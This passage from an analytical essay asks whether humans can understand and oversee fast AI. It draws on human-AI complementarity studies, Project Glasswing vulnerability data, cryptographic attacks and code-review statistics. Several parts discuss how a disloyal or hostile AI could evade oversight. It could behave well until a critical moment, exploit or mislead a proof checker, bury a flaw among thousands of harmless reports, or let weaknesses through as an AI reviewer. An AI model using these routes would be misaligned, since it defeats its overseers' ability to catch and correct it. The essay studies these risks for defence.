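Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference on average, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes explanations will let weaker thinkers supervise stronger ones. But in over 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, and the researchers think dividing tasks differently might work better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that these experiments predate the leading language models and mostly used simpler systems.

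Newer studies have found much the same. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that combining human and AI judgements improved accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect way of combining their judgements could have improved accuracy by at most 8.9 points.

The most relevant study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), tested people on the kind of work that supervising AI involves, such as spotting deception or dangerous plans. It collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time without help, and the AI was right 65.3% of the time. The groups and the AI made different mistakes, so somebody who always knew which of them to trust would have been right 78% of the time.

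Shi and colleagues found that help from AI made people worse at catching its errors. On questions the AI got wrong, unaided people were right 36.7% of the time. When an AI gave them three possible answers with reasons, their accuracy fell to 20.6%. A second method, in which the AI split each task into smaller parts, reduced accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8%. Both methods made people more accurate on questions the AI got right, so their overall scores barely changed. But an opponent would try to create situations in which the defenders' AI was wrong. The researchers also tried many ways of choosing automatically between the human and AI answers, and on average even the best did slightly worse than using the better source alone.

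The study's participants were paid online workers, and experts with more time might do better. The comparison also wasn't a controlled trial. Still, the result suggests that defenders should ask people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's answer. A second AI would be a poorer substitute, because the two models compared in the study tended to get the same questions wrong more often than a person and a model did.

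### Understanding or delegating

Defenders aided by AI have to decide how much to understand before they act. Suppose the power company now has an AI helper that takes three minutes to detect an intruder, work out what it is doing and prepare a response. A manager then spends an hour working through its explanation before approving the response. Here is how many moves the intruder makes before the response takes effect.

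| Time between the intruder's moves | With an hour of human review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 3 | Less than 1 |
| 1 minute | 63 | 3 |
| 1 second | 3,780 | 180 |

These numbers are again invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A better helper could reduce the three minutes to three seconds, but the manager would still need an hour. If people insist on understanding every move, their share of the delay will grow as both machines get faster, until it is nearly all of the delay.

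The company could instead let the helper act at once. The company's safety would then depend on whether the helper was competent and loyal. People's ability to understand the opponent's plan would protect them only indirectly, through how they had chosen and tested the helper. A good record would be limited reassurance. If a helper makes 1,000 decisions a day and errs at random once in 10,000, the company can plan for a mistake about every ten days. But a disloyal helper might make no mistakes until a decision that mattered.

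Human review can also fail without anyone noticing. If the manager tends to accept the helper's mistakes, as people did in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, the company loses an hour and gains little safety. Reading the helper's reasoning may not solve this. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the visible reasoning of leading AI models is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing.

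### Doing the thinking beforehand

People can avoid part of this dilemma by doing their thinking before a conflict begins, when they have plenty of time.

One way to act in time is to agree beforehand on rules that a simple machine can apply. US stock exchanges automatically stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. They did so four times in March 2020, and nobody had to understand why prices were falling. Knight Capital could have saved most of its money with a similar rule for its own account. But an intelligent opponent can study such rules, and may stay just below the limits or set off false alarms until people switch the system off.

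Defenders can also demand proof that a program is secure. The AI that designs it could supply a mathematical proof that it has certain properties, and a small, trusted checker could confirm the proof quickly. Barak and Edelman hope that AI tools will make it possible to protect many more systems this way. People would still have to understand what the proof establishes, even if they didn't read it, much as Buzzard inspected about a hundred lines of the Fermat proof and left the other 13 million to a computer. That is much less work, but people could still overlook that the proven properties aren't enough to make the system secure. For example, a lock proven to open only with the right code gives no protection if somebody has written the code on the door. Thane Ruthenis, replying in Kokotajlo's discussion, argued that a superintelligence could exploit flaws in the checker itself, or lead people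 to misread what it had proved. And nobody knows how to state "this plan is safe for humanity" in a form that a computer could check.

Slowing the opponent helps as much as speeding up the defence. AlphaStar lost most of its strength when its developers limited it to a tenth of its normal rate of action. People can impose delays while they still control the AI's surroundings, for example by requiring a day's wait for approval of large payments or orders for computer chips. Buterin favours a treaty on the most advanced computing hardware to slow the development of the riskiest AI. He warns that military projects, which he thinks are the main source of danger, would demand exemptions.

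Finally, people can make themselves harder to attack, which Buterin calls armouring the sheep instead of hunting the wolves. For a new infectious disease, he estimates that cleaner air could reduce the spread by a factor of 4, rapid tests that show people when to stay at home by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, which together make 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. If each patient would otherwise infect 15 others, each would now infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out even if nobody understood who had started it or why. He argues that such defences needn't be perfect, because an AI already in a strong position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

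Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better where possible, but notes that societies mostly deal with murder by catching murderers, since they can't give everybody body armour. Defences also have to be ready in time. Filters take years to install, and in software an attacker with a newer model may find holes that the defenders' older tools missed.

Some of the most important decisions are slow. In *AI 2027*, for example, officials hand over control one step at a time. They would lose very little by taking an hour to understand each step, or even a month, unless a rival was likely to use that month to get ahead.

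## Evidence from software security, cryptography and code review

Many programmers, cryptographers and scientific reviewers now face a real version of the problem that the manager had in the invented power company. AI systems find flaws, attack cryptographic schemes and write programs much faster than people can, and people have to understand the results and act on them. Their conditions are easier than those of a defender against a superintelligence, because the AI normally explains what it has found and isn't choosing its moves to defeat them.

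### How long attacks and repairs take

Programmers can quickly understand most software security flaws once somebody points them out. Anthropic's public dashboard of flaws found by its models (Anthropic, 2026) includes one in NSS, the library that handles encrypted connections for Firefox. When two computers set up a connection, they tell each other which optional features they support. NSS had room for 22 of these features, but there were 23, so it could write the last one into memory that the program was using for something else. The programmers had missed this, although they needed no new idea to see it.

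An attacker can understand such a flaw as easily as a defender can, and usually has less to do afterwards. The security firm VulnCheck found that in the first half of 2025, attacks on 32% of newly exploited flaws had begun on or before the day the flaw became public. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that, within the year, companies fully repaired only about 54% of flaws in the equipment that connects their networks to the internet. The median repair took 32 days. Attackers never use most published flaws, so a slow repair often does no harm, but it is hard to tell in advance which flaws they will use.

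By 2026, AI had made it cheap to turn an explanation of a software flaw into an attack. Firefox's code is public, so when its developers fix a flaw, anyone can read the fix before most users receive it. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested what GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, could do with such fixes. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

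Programmers traditionally keep a security flaw secret until a fix is ready. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that this protects users less than it used to, because AI agents can work out the flaw from small public clues. He wants projects to write and release fixes faster.

### Early access for defenders

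In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. The plan, called Project Glasswing, was to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had a model as good. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had already found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

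Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Each project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, decide what goes into the code. The May figures here come from The Decoder, and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard.

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
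| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The patched share of the reported flaws doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the maintainers were still falling behind. Over those 23 weeks, about 149 flaws were reported each week and about 23 were patched, so the number of unpatched reports rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers would have had to patch six or seven times as fast just to stop the backlog growing.

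Anthropic estimated in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. That average presumably covers only the flaws they had patched, 75 of the 530 serious ones reported by then. Some maintainers had asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

The true backlog is probably smaller than 4,458, because some reports are wrong or trivial. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only about a sixth of the total, and Anthropic sends many reports to maintainers unchecked. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) recounts that the team behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, spent hours in May on five supposedly confirmed flaws and confirmed only one, which was minor. Of 34 later reports, curl rejected 19, rated six as minor and had not yet decided on the other nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing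 Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

Patrick Garrity, who wrote that article, counts only 217 repairs and calls the result "a staggering failure". Cornelißen explains that the lower number covers flaws that Anthropic's detailed list marks as fixed, while 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, even if they never answered the report. He also notes that VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities. But the security expert Bruce Schneier had doubts too. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he found it odd that almost nothing had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. By either count, maintainers had left most of the reports unpatched.

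Companies that repaired their own code did much better. Anthropic reports that its business customers used a weaker, publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could change the code themselves, whereas in open-source projects a volunteer usually has to check each report, write a repair and publish it. *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) describes how the group that handles security reports for many JavaScript projects stopped all such work from September 17 to October 6 so that its people could rest. No emergency came up, and the group still published 34 flaws that month, its highest number so far.

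Anthropic has started to direct its help accordingly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. In October, Anthropic began offering projects an optional service that sends them findings without waiting for human review. Maintainers get reports sooner but have more checking to do.

### What a six-month head start is worth

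Early access to a model helps defenders only until attackers have a similar one. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, without the limits a company might place on its use, so these models are a reasonable guide to what attackers can get. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity ability, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

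The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a gap of four to seven months between slightly older open-weight models and the frontier on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. General ability spreads faster still. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind in December.

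Project Glasswing had been running for almost seven months when Anthropic published its November figures. If Barry's estimate applied to Mythos Preview, attackers would by then have been about to get a similar model, and maintainers had patched only one in eight of the reported flaws. Seven months was plenty of time for Mozilla, which had paid staff and controlled its own releases. Users also have to install a patch before it protects them.

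By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two of them. That may mean early access worked, or that most of the flaws were of little use to an attacker. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a broader wave of critical flaws announced in late October and soon nicknamed "Black October". He sees this as the moment the risks began to materialise, but also thinks overworked emergency teams are a sign that the system is working. The timing fits Barry's estimate, though it doesn't prove that anyone found the flaws with an open-weight model.

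Uren (2026), writing for Lawfare, argues that progress in open-weight models has made the debate about restricting Mythos pointless. That goes too far if a six-month head start is enough to protect the most important systems. But defenders would have that head start only over people who depend on open-weight models. If the newest AI were itself the attacker, they would have no lead over it.

### Attacks on encryption

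Cryptography is a harder test of understanding, because attacks on it often use advanced mathematics. In July 2026 Anthropic published a new attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had passed two rounds of expert review in a contest to become a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the attack significantly weakened HAWK but did not affect any system in use.

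Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to develop and verify the attack, according to The Hacker News (2026). For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. The larger versions remained impractical to break.

HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the attack became public. Qtonic Quantum warns that this doesn't show how long they took to understand the attack, because Anthropic had sent it to them in June and they had weeks to check the mathematics. Still, specialists understood within weeks a flaw that reviewers had missed for years. The designers could also respond at once, because nobody was relying on HAWK and they only had to withdraw a proposal.

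On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results that an internal Claude model had found about cryptographic methods people rely on. The US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA are designed to resist quantum computers, and their security depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Most of the results support the security of lattice methods, but one is a new attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time.

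An algorithm takes exponential time if its work grows like 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the problem. Quasi-polynomial growth, such as n^(log₂ n), is far slower. At n = 1,024, 2ⁿ has 309 digits, while n^(log₂ n) is 2¹⁰⁰, which has 31. A quasi-polynomial attack can be a major discovery and still be far too slow to carry out. It may also not apply to the exact problems a standard uses.

Within days, a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded that the attack did not break either standard. The group expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep adopting the new methods. On December 3, NIST, the US agency responsible for the standards, said it remained confident in them. A computer had already checked the proofs, so the experts could concentrate on what the results meant in practice.

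If the panel had found that the standards were broken, the world could not have replaced them in days. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could break the encryption most widely used on the internet, and specialists could follow his argument as soon as he published it. NIST asked for new methods in 2016 and published the first replacement standards in 2024. A draft plan from that year would end use of the vulnerable methods by 2035, 41 years after Shor's discovery.

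For much of that time people had little reason to hurry, because nobody could build the computer that Shor's method needs. But the final stage alone, from published standards to full use, would take 11 years under that plan. Engineers have to find every place where an organisation uses encryption, including bank cards, cars and machines that nobody has updated for years. Then they have to replace the encryption without cutting off anyone who still uses the old method. According to PostQuantum, a website about this transition, most organisations are not prepared to switch methods quickly.

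The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple test for whether a change comes in time. Let x be the number of years a secret must stay secret, y the number of years needed to change the encryption, and z the number of years until someone can break the old method. If

x + y > z

then some secrets will come out too early, because an opponent can record encrypted messages today and read them later. Suppose a hospital must protect records for 10 years and needs 8 years to change its systems, and an attack becomes possible in 15. The records it sends in the last three years before the change will be readable too soon. If its experts had understood the attack a month sooner, this would have helped only if the hospital had also started work a month sooner.

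### Code review

In software companies, a programmer usually proposes a change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI within a year. They did it in ten months, going from 21 to 44 pull requests per developer a month. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

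The total number of pull requests grew even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

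The number of pull requests with a written comment rose by about two-thirds, to 65% of the original volume (21% of 3.1), so people didn't review less in total. The number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11% of the original volume to 32% of a volume 3.1 times as large. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before.

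The company faced the dilemma between understanding and delegating, and mostly delegated. This did no visible harm on the measures He and colleagues used. The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged into the code, the developer who had submitted it was no more likely to propose a bug fix there than a new feature. He and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because they could not see which files each change affected.

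Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem with it, so this measure misses unnoticed problems. The open-source flaws that Mythos Preview found were in code that maintainers had accepted and kept. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts can also miss failures in service and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. They found that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times, but could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old mistakes or new ones made by AI. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, and the data cannot support a stronger conclusion.

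This was a single company that was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit its spending on it, so others may have gained less. Complaints about the burden on reviewers are common, though. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what programmers write on the subject, includes articles in which they claim that AI has merely lengthened the review queue.

### Papers and their authors

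Scientific reviewers have a similar queue, and authors may also not understand the papers they submit. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings and listed 1,665 for 2027. If every paper needs three reviews, the total rises from about 2,400 to almost 5,000.

A year earlier, STOC's *Experimental Program* offered authors comments from a tool based on Google's Gemini model, so that they could correct mathematical mistakes before submitting their 2026 papers. The organisers still allow AI for 2027, but they say it has become much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. They now limit each person to five submissions, make submissions public with the authors' names, and require a video for each paper in which an author explains the work.

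The video rule moves some of the work from reviewers to authors. An author may spend days preparing a clear explanation that a reviewer can watch in minutes. The rule also makes it likely that at least one person can explain the argument. But an author could learn to present an argument well and still miss an error in it, and the rule doesn't add reviewers. The conference has only just started using these rules, so nobody knows yet how well they work.

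### Repair and attention

Deutsch's followers can draw some encouragement from all three fields. Specialists understood the attack on HAWK and the lattice results, and curl's maintainers rejected reports from an AI because the reports were wrong or trivial, not because they were too deep. Mozilla and the companies that patched their own code also kept up with many new flaws. They had staff, authority over the code and AI to help them, much as Barak and Edelman would have predicted.

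Better AI may help defenders catch up where they fell behind on repairs. It can write and test patches, and might one day find every place where a bank uses an old form of encryption. But somebody must still decide to install the fixes, and even an excellent plan for replacing a bank's cash machines will not make the bank replace them any sooner.

A shortage of attention is harder to fix. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can report, and reviewers mostly have to understand whether a flaw is real and how much it matters. By November the outside firms had not looked at 31,590 of the possible flaws. A competent engineer could probably understand almost any of them, but there were too few engineers to understand them all in time.

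A hostile AI could exploit that shortage without using any ideas too difficult for people to understand. It could bury one important flaw among thousands of harmless reports, or put a weakness in a change that nobody is likely to read. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about a third of pull requests had no human reviewer by April 2026. AI reviewers looked at most pull requests, but if they were copies of the model that wrote the code, they might have missed the same weakness or even let it through on purpose.
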